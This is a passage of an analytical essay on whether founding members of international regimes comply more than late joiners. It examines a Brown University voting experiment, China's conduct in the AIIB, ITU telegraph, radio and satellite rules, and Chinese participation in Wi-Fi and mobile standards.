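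The experiment involved 276 students at Brown University, divided into groups of four. The students played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners from their group. Two players who cooperated earned 50 points each, and two who defected earned 40 each. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator 10. Defecting therefore earned a player more points whatever the other player did, and by the tenth round only about 7 percent cooperated.

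Each group then voted on whether to fine a player who defected against a cooperator. The fine cut the defector's earnings from 60 points to 48, so cooperating became the best reply to a partner who cooperated. For some groups, the computer counted the votes. For others, it ignored them and decided at random whether to impose the fine. The computer told the students which had happened, and they played ten more rounds.

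This design lets us compare students who voted the same way and faced the same fine, but differed in whether their group or the computer had chosen it. Among those who had voted for the fine, 82 percent cooperated in the next round when their group had chosen it, and 58 percent when the computer had imposed it. Since all these students had supported the fine, selection cannot explain the 24-percentage-point gap.

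Dal Bó and colleagues also found that cooperation was about 55 points higher in groups that voted the fine in than in groups that voted it down. They attributed about 4 points to the different mix of voters, about 36 to the fine itself, and the remaining 14 to the group having chosen the fine. Those 14 points are the closest thing in this evidence to a measured ownership effect.

Players also learn from a vote that others want to cooperate, which might make cooperating seem safer. To check this, the researchers ran more sessions with 148 students. Some learned that at least two members of their group had voted for the fine, although the computer had imposed it. Among supporters of the fine in these groups, 62.5 percent cooperated, still well below 82 percent. Dal Bó and colleagues estimate that this information explains only about a fifth of the effect. *Democracy and resilient pro-social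 behavioral change*, a later experimental paper, cites several other studies that suggest a similar remaining effect, which it calls the "democracy premium".

The students who voted against the fine matter at least as much for the claim about founding members. Having a vote made almost no difference to them in the first round afterward, when 41 percent cooperated if their group had chosen the fine and 42 percent if the computer had imposed it. They cooperated more in some later rounds if their group had chosen it, but partly because they were meeting more cooperative partners. A great power that takes part in drafting and loses on the clauses it cares about is in much the same position as these students.

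The fine also turned the game into a fragile coordination problem, in which cooperating was the better choice only if a student was at least 94 percent sure that the partner would cooperate too. The vote may have helped by giving everyone a reason to expect the same behaviour. No group could vote to cooperate while leaving the temptation to cheat intact, so the experiment provides little evidence about restraint regimes.

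### From small states and students to great powers

These findings apply only partly to great powers. Elsig and Milewicz weighted 192 states equally. The average UN mission in their data had about ten people, but the United States averaged 116, Russia 82 and China 66. One more diplomat may let a small state attend a drafting group it would otherwise miss, but a great power can usually cover every group. The treaties were also open to every state, so the study cannot show how a great power reacts to exclusion, which was Zhou Enlai's complaint.

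The EU evidence is more useful because it includes several large states and measures what they did after joining. It suggests that power makes breaches more likely. Italy, France and Germany often let cases go to court, and some states have defied the court's rulings, while Denmark and Portugal tend to give in early. Most other regimes have nothing as strong as the Commission or the court, so a great power should find it easier to resist them. But the good record of the eastern members may be a poor guide to how great powers behave when they join late. The eastern members badly wanted to enter and had to accept the EU's conditions, whereas a regime that needs a great power has less leverage over it.

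The students are the least like great powers, and Dal Bó and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to a state or nation. They expect the results to be most useful for small groups, such as villages and firms. In the experiment, the person who voted also decided whether to cooperate a few minutes later. In a state, different people usually make these decisions, often years apart. The experiment may therefore be a better guide to a technical committee whose members write a standard and then go home to apply it than to a president deciding whether to honour an agreement that a predecessor's diplomats negotiated.

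## How has China behaved in the bank it founded?

The AIIB finances railways, power plants, water systems and other infrastructure, mostly in Asia. It opened in January 2016, and by September 2026 it had approved more than $79 billion for over 400 projects, according to Xinhua's *AIIB annual meeting eyes greater development impact, innovation* (2026). The bank does not regulate a technology, and its charter places few obligations on its members, who must pay for their shares, let the bank's money cross their borders freely and avoid trying to influence its staff.

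The bank is still a useful case because China did about as much to found it as one state can. China proposed the bank, supplied the most capital and hosts the headquarters. The bank is also the nearest precedent for WAICO, another institution China initiated. If founding an institution makes a great power comply with its rules, the effect should be visible here.

### A charter adapted from older banks

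China's president, Xi Jinping, proposed the bank in October 2013 on a visit to Southeast Asia. A UN commission had suggested something similar in 2005, and a Chinese think tank had done so in 2009. Twenty-two Asian governments signed a memorandum in October 2014, and negotiators finished the charter seven months later.

They could work this fast because they were adapting an existing model. Lichtenstein (2018), in *Governance of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Comparative Context*, traces the charter to that of the Asian Development Bank (ADB, founded in 1965), which in turn followed the World Bank's. Lichtenstein writes as an insider, having been the AIIB's first general counsel and before that a World Bank lawyer, and explains the borrowing as a way to win credibility, since investors, rating agencies and borrowers already understood the older banks.

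The People's Republic had no part in writing either of the older charters. So although China initiated the AIIB, it had a much smaller role in devising the bank's rules, and when it complies with them it is often following rules that other states wrote.

Several terms look like concessions to the European governments that China wanted as founders. The charter that the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office published reserves a quarter of the shares, and three of the twelve seats on the board of directors, for members from outside Asia and Oceania. China received 297,804 of the 750,000 regional shares, or 40 percent, but its portion falls to 30 percent when the 250,000 shares for outside members are included. The bank must also choose its president on merit, follow its own environmental and social policies, and let firms from any country compete for contracts, so it cannot reserve work for Chinese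 builders.

It is hard to tell how much China minded any of this, and it got other terms that suited it besides the headquarters. An applicant that does not conduct its own foreign relations must apply through the member responsible for them, and Beijing considers Taiwan to be such an applicant. The directors are also part-time and live elsewhere, which saves money but means that management gets less daily supervision. Lichtenstein notes that the United States had insisted on resident directors at the World Bank in the 1940s and argued for them again at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development in 1990.

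### Who can block what

A member's votes come from three sources. It has one vote for each share, plus the 600 extra votes if it is a founding member. "Basic votes", which the bank divides equally among all members, make up 12 percent of the total. Shares and founding votes therefore make up the other 88 percent, so the total number of votes, V, is

V = (S + 600F) / 0.88,

where S is the number of shares and F the number of founding members. AIIB's *Condensed Financial Statements (Unaudited)* (2026) list 106 members holding 976,322 shares at the end of June 2026. With fifty-four founding members, V is about 1,146,275, and each member has about 1,298 basic votes.

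| Member | Share votes | Founding votes | Basic votes | Total | Percent of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 297,804 | 600 | 1,298 | 299,702 | 26.1 |
| India | 83,673 | 600 | 1,298 | 85,571 | 7.5 |
| Maldives | 72 | 600 | 1,298 | 1,970 | 0.17 |
| Timor-Leste (late joiner) | 160 | 0 | 1,298 | 1,458 | 0.13 |

The Week's *China's former Vice Finance Minister Zou Jiayi is AIIB's new President* (2025) gives China a slightly higher figure, 26.54 percent, from the bank's data. The difference probably arises because the bank suspends votes on shares that members have failed to pay for, which reduces the total number of votes.

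Each founding member of the bank receives 600 extra votes. These give the Maldives 44 percent more votes than it would otherwise have, and put it ahead of Timor-Leste, which owns more than twice as many shares, but they add only 0.2 percent to China's total. Founders also have the right to choose a director or alternate director for their group of countries, permanently or in rotation, which also matters most to small states. China's power in the bank comes from its capital, so founder privileges can explain very little of its conduct.

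The most important decisions need a "Super Majority" of two-thirds of the members, holding at least three-quarters of the votes. These include electing or removing the president, increasing the bank's capital, suspending a member and amending most of the charter. China has more than a quarter of the votes, so it can block any of these decisions alone, though it needs other members' support to pass them. Any thirty-six of the 106 members can also block them.

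China cannot veto individual loans, although Global Trade Review's *AIIB launches with China behind the wheel* reported in 2015 that it could. The directors approve loans by a simple majority of votes cast. They need three-quarters of all votes only to set major policies or delegate their approval powers to the president. AIIB's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) record one such vote in December 2025, on a revised policy for managing financial risk.

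China's veto is also secure. The charter authorises one million shares, and if other members bought every share still available, China would keep about 25.5 percent of the votes. Authorising more shares requires a Super Majority, and each member may then buy enough to maintain its proportion of the capital. The other members therefore cannot suspend China, remove its veto or rewrite the charter against its wishes. This makes China's conduct in the AIIB poor evidence of whether it would stay in a regime that turned against it.

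### Has any rule cost China something it wanted?

According to the accounts, China's paid-in capital in the bank is nearly $6 billion, 30.5 percent of the total, and it provides about 110,000 square metres of offices in Beijing free of charge. The Chinese government and Chinese state-owned companies owed the bank much less, $1.9 billion in June 2026, or about 6 percent of its outstanding loans. But China wanted the bank to exist, so funding it did not mean giving up something it wanted.

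Lending to India is a better test. The charter forbids the bank's officials to let a member's politics influence their decisions. India is the bank's biggest beneficiary, despite its border clashes with China and barriers to Chinese investment, according to *China's answer to World Bank faces its next test*, a column by Una Galani of Reuters in the Oman Observer. Southern Asia produced 38 percent of the bank's revenue from loans and guarantees in the first half of 2026. China has tolerated lending to India for a decade, which is some evidence of restraint, but it had other reasons to do so. It could not have blocked the loans alone, and a bank that shunned India, its second-largest shareholder, would have lost much of its business and its claim to be more than an arm of Beijing.

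In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the AIIB suspended its business with Russia and Belarus. China had refused to join the Western sanctions, and Galani contrasts the bank's quick decision with the conduct of China's own development banks. But the AIIB borrows most of its money on international markets, and lending to a heavily sanctioned state could have made borrowing harder. China could also still finance Russia through other banks. At most, China gave up one channel for helping a partner in order to protect an institution it valued.

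The hold is better evidence about the two states it affected, Russia and Belarus. Russia is a founding member with $1.3 billion of paid-in capital, while Belarus joined late and has only 641 shares. Under the charter, either could have left and asked the bank to buy back its shares at book value. Both were still members in June 2026. The two are far from perfectly matched, but the founder and the late joiner responded to the same adverse decision in the same way.

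The AIIB's clearest conflict with Chinese financial interests concerns poor countries that cannot repay their debts. Beijing had argued that the International Monetary Fund and similar lenders should share the losses, while the AIIB, according to Galani, called for development banks to remain exempt. Suppose a country owes $40 million to development banks, $30 million to Chinese state banks and $30 million to other lenders, and its creditors must forgive $30 million in total. If all of them share the loss in proportion to what they are owed, the Chinese banks lose $9 million. If the development banks are exempt, the Chinese banks lose $15 million. The AIIB can therefore oppose its main founder in public. But China did not have to follow the bank's opinion, and as the largest shareholder it also gains when borrowers repay the AIIB in full.

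The environmental rules provide little evidence about China's compliance, since they mainly bind the bank's staff and borrowers. Galani reports complaints that the bank defers too much to borrowing governments when local people object to a project. AIIB also found, in its own review of late 2025, that it had met 88 percent of its disclosure requirements, down from 99 percent a year earlier. Ten of forty-five project documents were late, some by up to 45 working days. These are lapses by the bank, and nothing suggests that China caused them.

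None of these cases clearly shows China giving up something important because an AIIB rule required it. In the earlier model's terms, the rules are close to what China would have chosen, so its compliance provides little evidence about any ownership effect.

### Disputes over Chinese control

A member can also break the charter by quietly pressuring the bank's staff. In June 2023 Bob Pickard, a Canadian who ran the bank's communications, resigned and said that Communist Party members dominated the bank. Canada's finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, immediately froze the government's dealings with the bank and ordered a review. The bank called the allegations baseless, and its internal review found no evidence to support them.

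Neither side's account settles the matter. Pickard had worked inside the bank, but the presence of party members does not show that they changed its decisions, and the bank was investigating itself. Stronger evidence would be a loan or policy that served Beijing at the bank's expense. The Tokyo-based Institute for International Monetary Affairs (2017) found no significant evidence that the bank was "a China-centric agency", although it thought the bank still had to address such concerns. Its assessment carries some weight because Japan had declined to join, but it came only a year after the bank opened.

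In January 2026, Zou Jiayi, a former Chinese vice finance minister, succeeded Jin Liqun as president of the AIIB. Urgewald, a German group that campaigns on the environmental and social effects of finance, argued in *AIIB moves closer to Beijing's center of power* (2026) that the appointment brought the bank closer to the Chinese leadership. But Jin had also been a vice finance minister, so the two presidents' backgrounds differ less than this suggests.

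China could not have elected Zou alone. A candidate needs three-quarters of the votes, so Zou also needed the support of members holding about two-thirds of the votes outside China's control. But no candidate could have won without China. The bank has now had two Chinese presidents in a row, despite the charter's promise of an open contest. So far China has treated the presidency much as other powers have treated the top jobs at similar institutions. Lichtenstein points out that Americans have always led the World Bank, Europeans the International Monetary Fund and Japanese the ADB.

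The choice of president matters more at the AIIB than the charter alone would suggest, because the directors have delegated some project approvals to the president. One early deal under Zou could be read as helpful to Beijing. Ren and Zhou (2026) report in *AIIB to boost infrastructure connectivity via scaled-up financing* that the bank guaranteed debt so that Pakistan could issue its first "panda bond", a bond that a foreign borrower sells in China. Pakistan is a close partner of China, and such bonds promote the use of China's currency. But Pakistan is also a founding member with large financing needs, and the bank approved its first project in South Africa in the same year. This one guarantee is not enough to show that the bank has changed direction.

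### Founders and later entrants

The other members allow a rough comparison between those that signed the charter in 2015 and those that came later.

| Measure, June 2026 | Signed in 2015 | Approved later |
|---|---|---|
| States and territories | 57 | 54 |
| Completed membership | 57 | 49 |
| Portion of the bank's shares | 96.7% | 3.3% |

At first sight, the original signatories look far more committed than the later applicants. All the signatories eventually joined and none has left, while five of the later applicants have yet to complete their membership, including Venezuela, one of the first thirteen that AIIB (2017) announced in March 2017.

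The gap in funding mostly reflects how the founders divided the capital. The charter allotted more than 98 percent of the shares to the original signatories, so states that joined later could not buy a large stake. Many of these states are also small or poor.

Signing at the start did not guarantee that a country would take the shares set aside for it. The charter allotted 31,810 shares to Brazil and 5,905 to South Africa, but neither had ratified it by May 2019, according to an AIIB securities filing. When they did join, they took 50 shares each, which reduced Brazil's subscription from nearly $3.2 billion to $5 million. Canada joined late but took 9,954 shares, worth almost $1 billion.

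Canada is also the member that froze its dealings with the bank, while founders such as Britain, Germany and Australia did not. This fits the idea that late joiners are less attached to the bank. But Pickard was Canadian, and relations between Canada and China were already poor in 2023, so any Canadian government would have found the allegations hard to ignore. Canada still held all its shares three years later.

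### The American and Japanese decisions to stay out

Xi invited the United States and Japan to join, but both declined. Washington warned that the bank would serve as a tool of Chinese diplomacy and fall short of the World Bank's standards. It had some reason to suspect a political purpose, since the Congressional Research Service's *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB)* describes the bank as originally a way to finance Xi's "One Belt, One Road" programme of transport and trade links.

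American reluctance also had a long history. Lichtenstein recounts that the United States was at first unenthusiastic about both the Inter-American Development Bank and the ADB, partly because they might compete with the World Bank. It came to support the Inter-American bank after hostile crowds met Vice President Nixon in Latin America in 1958, and the ADB as it sought support in Southeast Asia during the Vietnam War. It had no comparable motive to join the AIIB. Japan had its own interest to protect, since it and the United States are the largest shareholders in the ADB, which a new Asian lender might rival.

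The absence of the United States and Japan seems to have cost the bank little money. Members have subscribed $97.6 billion of the $100 billion in authorised capital, and the three main rating agencies all give the bank their top rating. Of its more than 360 projects, over 130 were financed jointly with other development banks, according to its January fact sheet (AIIB, 2026). The World Bank took part in 56 and the ADB in 67. The United States and Japan therefore have some indirect influence on how the AIIB lends, as the leading shareholders in those two banks.

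The greater loss was a counterweight to China. The negotiators divided the regional shares mainly by the size of each economy. If Japan had joined and its economy had counted for two-fifths as much as China's, the same method would have given China about 262,000 shares and 22.5 percent of the votes, too few for a veto of its own. The Center for Global Development, an American research institute, reported China's actual share of the votes as 26.06 percent in 2015. American membership alone would not have had this effect, because the United States would have drawn its shares from the quarter reserved for countries outside the region, at the expense of Europe and Brazil. With Japan in the talks, however, China might have insisted on a different formula.

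## Do powers that arrived late follow telecommunication and technical standards?

The AIIB required China to do very little that it did not already want to do. Telecommunication rules are more demanding because they specify which frequencies a state's transmitters may use and how its equipment must connect with other countries' equipment. They also provide a longer record of powers that arrived late, since Britain, the United States and China all joined after other states had written the first rules.

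The central organisation is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that coordinates the use of radio spectrum and satellite orbits and publishes standards for networks. Its forerunner, the International Telegraph Union, was founded in 1865.

### Britain and the United States

Before 1865, telegrams often stopped at the border. In 1850, a French operator in the border office at Strasbourg copied out each telegram for Baden and handed it to a colleague from Baden, who translated it and sent it on. Prussia, whose territory was scattered, needed fifteen conventions with other German states to link Berlin to the edges of its kingdom. According to ITU's *Paris, 1865* (2015), France then brought twenty European states together in Paris, gave each one vote, and obtained a single convention after two and a half months of talks.

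Little of the Telegraph Union's founding text was new. Fari, Balbi and Richeri (2015), in *The Formative Years of the Telegraph Union*, count three wholly new articles out of 61, while ITU counts eleven innovations in 63. On either count, the founders mostly signed rules they were already applying under earlier treaties. Their later compliance would therefore be a clear example of a selection effect.

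Britain and the United States were absent because private companies ran their telegraphs, and the Union required its members to have a publicly managed service. France did not invite Britain. Some British firms nonetheless accepted common rules before their government had a vote on them, because one of the two earlier European unions had opened its agreements to private firms, including the Submarine Telegraph Company.

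Britain's private telegraph companies faced complaints at home about errors, delays and high prices. BT's *private telegraph companies* describes how Frank Ives Scudamore campaigned for the Post Office to take them over, comparing them unfavourably with the state services on the Continent. Parliament agreed to nationalise them. Private ownership had kept Britain out of the Union, which it joined in 1871 without having helped draft the original convention.

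Joining late was easy. A state only had to notify the French government through diplomatic channels, and existing members had good reason to welcome newcomers because a telegraph network becomes more useful as it reaches more people.

Austria objected to being left out. It had signed the first international telegraph treaty, with Prussia, in 1849, but France at first planned to invite only the states that had attended two conferences in 1858. The head of the Austrian telegraphs complained to his Swiss counterpart, who took up the case, and France extended the invitation to Austria, Russia and Turkey. Great powers evidently cared about attending. But because France gave way, nobody can know whether Austria would have refused a convention so close to the rules it already followed.

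The United States stayed out of the Telegraph Union, and it first signed the international Telegraph Regulations in 1949, according to ITU's *International Telegraph and Telephone Conference (Paris, 1949)*. Even then it refused to sign the Telephone Regulations, which applied mostly to European countries. (The same history says that the United States had by then been a member for 85 years, which would mean that it joined a year before the Union existed.)

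Radio is a better test, because the United States helped to write the rules and then declined to accept them. The American ambassador, Tower, reported that delegates in Berlin had signed a radio convention on 3 November 1906, subject to ratification. The convention set common rules for messages between ships and the shore. A trade journal, the *Electrical World*, later wrote that no government had played a more prominent part in framing it than the American one. But American radio companies opposed it, and one of them, the National Electric Signaling Company, told Congress in 1910, "All that we ask is to be let alone". The Senate did not ratify the convention.

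*History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes the problems the United States faced by staying out of the convention. David Todd, who headed the navy's radio division, complained in 1911 that foreign stations accepted messages from American ships only as a courtesy. Foreign ships off the American coast got no reply to their calls, or learned that a station dealt only with certain ships. Late that year, the states that had ratified the convention withdrew the United States' invitation to the next conference, in London. The Senate's foreign relations committee took up the neglected convention on 21 February 1912. Only one company opposed it at the hearing, which lasted just a few hours, and the Senate approved it in April. The other states then renewed the invitation.

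Congress then passed a law requiring radio stations and operators to have licences. Howeth rejects the common view that the sinking of the *Titanic* on 15 April prompted the law, because a Senate subcommittee had already finished its work on the bill. The disaster did, however, ensure that the bill passed.

The United States helped write the convention but took more than five years to ratify it, by which time every other signatory had done so. The threat of missing the next conference seems to have worked much faster. But the 1910 elections had also weakened the companies' allies in Congress, so the threat and the elections probably both mattered. Howeth, a navy captain writing the navy's history, had little sympathy for the companies. Either way, the other states used a seat at the next negotiation as a reward for ratifying, which reverses the usual claim that a seat leads to compliance.

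In 1932 the telegraph and radio conventions merged to create the ITU under its present name (ITU, *International Telegraph Conference (Madrid, 1932)*). According to Herring and Gross's *Telecommunications* (1936), the United States ratified the new convention and its general radio rules on 19 May 1934. This made it an early party to the merged organisation, though it still declined the telegraph rules.

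### How a satellite filing works

The Radio Regulations are the ITU's binding treaty on spectrum, and member states revise them every three or four years. They allocate each band of frequencies to particular uses, such as broadcasting, aviation or satellites. An operator that wants to use a satellite band then goes through these steps:

1. The operator applies to its own government, because only governments can file with the ITU. The filing describes the orbit, frequencies, power and area of coverage.
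2. The ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau checks the filing and publishes it. The date of receipt decides its place in the queue.
3. Other governments have four months to object that the new network could disturb theirs. For many satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the equator, the test is whether the newcomer would raise the noise in an existing system by more than 6 percent. If that system has a noise temperature of 150 kelvin (a standard measure of unwanted signal), an increase of more than 9 kelvin means that the two governments must negotiate.
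4. The governments and their operators look for a solution, such as lower power, different frequencies or more distance between the satellites.
5. The government notifies the Bureau of the final frequencies, and the Bureau enters them in a master register. The operator must start using them within seven years of the filing, or the claim lapses.

Registration gives a network the right to protection from interference by later networks. The Bureau cannot fine an operator that breaks the rules or switch off its transmitter, but the satellite rules form a coordination regime because breaking them usually hurts the operator too. If a company puts an unregistered satellite close to a neighbour that uses the same frequencies, its customers' dishes will pick up both signals, so its own service will suffer along with the neighbour's. The company has no right to protection, and the rules require it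 to give way. Lenders and insurers will see a risky investment, and other governments can refuse to let the company serve their territory.

The system is easier to exploit at the filing stage, because claiming a place in the queue costs far less than building a satellite. In the late 1980s Tonga claimed sixteen geostationary positions, far more than it could use, and hoped to lease them out. Large constellations in lower orbits created the same problem on a bigger scale. In 2019 governments therefore agreed that, in the bands most of these constellations use, an operator must launch 10 percent of its satellites within nine years of filing, half within twelve, and all of them within fourteen. If it falls short, its registered constellation is reduced to match what it has launched.

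China tested these limits in the last days of 2025 by filing for about 200,000 satellites. Two of the planned constellations, CTC-1 and CTC-2, would have 96,714 satellites each. To keep both constellations registered at full size, China would have to launch about 19,300 satellites by the end of 2034 and 96,700 by the end of 2037. SpaceX, the American company with the largest constellation, took more than six years to launch its first 10,000. If China launched only 2,000 CTC-1 satellites by the first deadline, it could keep at most 20,000 of that constellation's satellites in the register.

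China's satellite filings may well be unrealistic, but the rules allow them. In 2019, the United States filed for 30,000 additional satellites on behalf of SpaceX. China is using a queue that other states designed, and like them, it is trying to secure a place before competitors can.

### China in the ITU

The Republic of China joined the Telegraph Union in 1920, so no Chinese government was among its founders. The People's Republic took over the Chinese seat in 1972. *中国成功连任国际电信联盟理事国* (2026), a notice from China's industry ministry (MIIT), says that China has sat on the ITU's governing council ever since.

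China's influence grew slowly. Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer, joined the ITU's staff in the 1980s and later became director of its standards bureau, deputy head, and, from 2015 to 2022, secretary-general. Late entry did not keep a Chinese official from the top post, but reaching it took more than forty years.

China's compliance is harder to measure than its influence because no public count covers every case of interference, but a few disputes give some idea of it. In 1994 a Hong Kong company with Chinese state shareholders launched a satellite, Apstar-1, towards a position one degree from a Japanese satellite before the two sides had finished coordinating. Japan protested, and the operator moved Apstar-1 to a position several degrees away. This was a real concession, but it is weak evidence of respect for the rules themselves, because staying would also have exposed Apstar-1 to interference.

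China has also gained from the ITU's first-come, first-served system. It filed for the frequencies of its BeiDou navigation system on 17 April 2000. By Chinese accounts, engineers received the first satellite signals on those frequencies on 17 April 2007, a few hours before the claim would have lapsed. Some of the frequencies overlapped with ones the European Union wanted for an encrypted service on its own system, Galileo. The two sides negotiated for years and completed coordination under ITU procedures in 2015. China followed the procedure closely when it protected a Chinese claim, as any state would be expected to do.

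States comply less with telecommunication rules when they want to interfere with a signal. In February 2013 the BBC complained that someone was jamming its English shortwave broadcasts in China, and said the scale of the jamming pointed to a well-resourced country such as China. Western broadcasters had made similar complaints for years. A government that wants to keep out foreign news benefits when the signal fails, so it lacks the usual reason to comply.

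Russia's conduct suggests that breaking these rules has little to do with arriving late. The Russian Empire was one of the twenty states that founded the ITU in 1865. In 2024 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board, which considers disputes over interference, called on Russia to stop harmful interference with several European countries' satellites. The comparison is loose, because the Russian government of 1865 no longer exists and the later interference came during the war in Ukraine. Still, a founder and a late joiner seem to have broken the same kind of rule for similar reasons.

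### The 2026 elections

The ITU's members hold a plenipotentiary conference every four years to elect its leaders and set its priorities. At the latest one, in Doha in November 2026, they re-elected the American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, to a second term. She had no opponent and received 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. Members elected candidates from Bahrain, Japan, France and Estonia to the other four posts.

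China therefore holds none of the five top posts, but it kept its seat on the 48-member council. Its candidate, Cheng Jianjun, won another term on the twelve-member Radio Regulations Board. Cheng is vice-chair and is due to become chair in 2027, according to MIIT. A Chinese official would then lead the board, which interprets rules first written decades before the People's Republic was founded.

Russia, by contrast, did not win a place. Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, attributes this to members continuing to reject Russian leadership since the invasion of Ukraine. Alexander, a former American official who worked on these issues, presents the results as a victory for democratic governments. China's two seats fit that account less well. Members seem to have judged candidates by their governments' recent conduct, and joining early gave states no visible advantage.

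CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 members attended and 158 signed the final texts. China has kept competing for seats since losing the top job in 2022, but this is only mild evidence of commitment, because leaving would put Chinese satellites and exporters at a disadvantage, while staying places little burden on China.

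### Who writes technical standards?

The Radio Regulations bind governments, but most technical standards are voluntary. Companies follow them because customers want products that work together. Several organisations write these standards, and their membership rules affect who has power in them.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), founded in 1906, covers electrical equipment, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), founded in 1947, covers most other subjects. The two have a joint committee for information technology. Their members are national standards bodies, each with one vote. The People's Republic of China joined the IEC in 1957 and ISO in 1978. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an engineering association based in the United States, produces the Wi-Fi standards. The people who write them usually take part as individuals,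 though most work for companies. Companies take part directly in 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards bodies that writes the standards for mobile networks.

Trade law makes standards harder for governments to ignore. The World Trade Organization requires its members to base mandatory technical rules on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. China accepted this obligation when it joined in 2001 and was in a dispute over Wi-Fi within two years.

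### WAPI: a rival to Wi-Fi security

Attackers could break early Wi-Fi encryption with freely available software. While the IEEE was working on a replacement, 802.11i, China published its own method, WAPI, in May 2003. The government planned to make WAPI compulsory for wireless equipment sold in the country. Part of the encryption was secret, and foreign manufacturers would have had to obtain it through about two dozen Chinese companies, some of which were their competitors.

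China had understandable reasons for wanting its own standard. The existing Wi-Fi encryption was insecure, Chinese companies were paying royalties on foreign technology, and the government did not want to depend on foreign cryptography. But manufacturers had already sold millions of Wi-Fi devices, and a separate Chinese standard would have required separate products. Intel said it would not meet the deadline. Three members of the American cabinet wrote to Beijing in March 2004 to object, and in April China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely.

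This is one of the clearer cases of China giving up something it visibly wanted, the kind of case proposed in the opening section as the best evidence of compliance that requires sacrifice. But China gave way mostly because of American pressure and the suppliers' refusal to cooperate, and no standards body had yet ruled on WAPI.

China next tried to make WAPI an international standard. In March 2006 the national bodies in ISO and the IEC voted on both methods, approving 802.11i and rejecting WAPI. China accused the supporters of 802.11i of unethical conduct and appealed, without success. The complaint fits Zhou Enlai's argument, since Chinese engineers had had little part in writing the Wi-Fi standard, but a losing competitor would have made the same complaint anyway.

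Beijing continued to support WAPI. From about 2009 the authorities approved mobile phones with Wi-Fi for sale in China if they also supported the standard, and foreign manufacturers, including Apple, added it. Under this compromise, Chinese phones could connect to ordinary Wi-Fi networks anywhere, while the government kept a domestic alternative that few people used.

### 3GPP: from outsider to leading contributor

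China had no part in writing GSM, the European standard behind most second-generation mobile phones, but Chinese operators adopted it in the 1990s. By 2001 China had more mobile subscribers than any other country, and most of them used GSM. Chinese companies had to pay foreign patent holders to use the standard.

China wanted a larger role in third-generation mobile standards. Bodies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and the United States founded 3GPP in December 1998, and a Chinese body joined in 1999. It was strictly a late joiner, but most of the technical work was still open. China had already proposed its own system, TD-SCDMA, which the ITU accepted in 2000 as one of several third-generation technologies. 3GPP included it in a release the following year.

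China had a rival standard in both cases. It tried to impose its Wi-Fi standard from outside, but in mobile telephony it got its standard accepted as an option within the common one. The mobile case looks much like the "better terms" explanation for founders' compliance, because China could follow the common standard without giving up its own technology.

China had mixed results with TD-SCDMA, its own third-generation standard. The government delayed third-generation licences until January 2009, partly to give TD-SCDMA time to mature. It then told China Mobile, the largest operator, to use TD-SCDMA, while the two smaller operators used the European-backed and American-backed alternatives. Few foreign operators wanted TD-SCDMA, so China Mobile had fewer phones to choose from. For the fourth generation, 3GPP wrote a standard with two closely related modes, one of which suited China Mobile's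 spectrum, and manufacturers could support both in the same device.

By the fifth generation of mobile standards (5G), Huawei was submitting more technical proposals than any other company. In 2019 the data firm IPlytics estimated that Chinese companies held about 34 percent of the patents declared essential to 5G, with Huawei alone holding about 15 percent.

These patent and proposal counts are imperfect measures of influence and effort, and they do not directly measure compliance. Companies declare their own patents, and the European body that keeps the main database does not check whether a product needs each one. A company can also raise its count by declaring several patents on closely related ideas or by submitting many minor proposals.

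In 2016, 3GPP had to choose how 5G phones would correct errors in transmission. Huawei had invested heavily in a method called polar codes, while Qualcomm and others supported an alternative called LDPC. The members chose LDPC for data and polar codes for control signals. Huawei built equipment that used both, so it complied even with the part of the decision that went against it. But equipment that used only polar codes would not have worked with other companies' phones, so Huawei had reason to comply even if it felt no ownership of the standard.

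Huawei also stayed when its access became less certain. After the United States restricted exports to the company in May 2019, the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group that certifies products, temporarily limited Huawei's participation. Huawei did not promote a separate Wi-Fi standard in response. The Alliance restored its access within weeks, so the episode was only a short test of whether Huawei would stay.

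### Timing, market size or compatibility?

| Standard | China's part in writing it | Conduct in China |
|---|---|---|
| GSM | None | Operators adopted it nationwide |
| Wi-Fi security | Little, and it proposed a rival | Government suspended the WAPI mandate, then required phones to support WAPI as well |
| Third-generation mobile | Wrote one of the options | Each of the three operators used a different option |
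| 5G | Leading contributor | Operators adopted the common standard |

Arriving early probably explains some of the difference between WAPI and 3GPP. By 2003 the basic Wi-Fi standard was six years old and already in products around the world, so a rival standard was a burden on everyone. In 1999 no third-generation network was in operation, so an extra option was easy to add. Arriving early mattered because the text was still open, which is different from having been a founder.

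India's experience supports this distinction. Its standards body joined 3GPP only in 2015, sixteen years after China's. It then promoted 5Gi, a variant of 5G designed for villages with widely spaced masts, and the ITU approved it. Indian operators objected that a separate version would make equipment more expensive. India's body and 3GPP settled the matter by adding 5Gi's main features to a later release of the common standard. India could still influence the rules despite joining very late because 3GPP publishes a new release every year or two. It would have had less chance of changing a treaty that members rarely amend.

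Market size alone cannot explain the contrast, since China was a huge market in both disputes. But voting rules affect how much influence a large market brings. In the 2006 ballot at ISO and the IEC, China had one vote, the same as much smaller countries. In 3GPP, its influence grew with the number of Chinese companies that could afford to send engineers and do research. China's large market helped fund those companies, so it gave China more power in 3GPP than in ISO.

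Compatibility explains more of the conduct in the four cases than any other factor. China adopted GSM without writing any of it, left ordinary Wi-Fi in place after losing the vote, and accepted the parts of 5G that Huawei had opposed. In each case, a separate standard would have raised costs for Chinese users and hurt exporters. China departed from the common standard when it saw a large enough gain in security, royalties or industrial policy, and it usually did so by adding a Chinese option instead of forbidding the foreign one.

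These cases can't rule out an ownership effect. Chinese engineers may well feel more loyal to 5G than to GSM, but China's operators adopted both, so adoption has not yet depended much on any such loyalty.

### Chinese policy and AI standards

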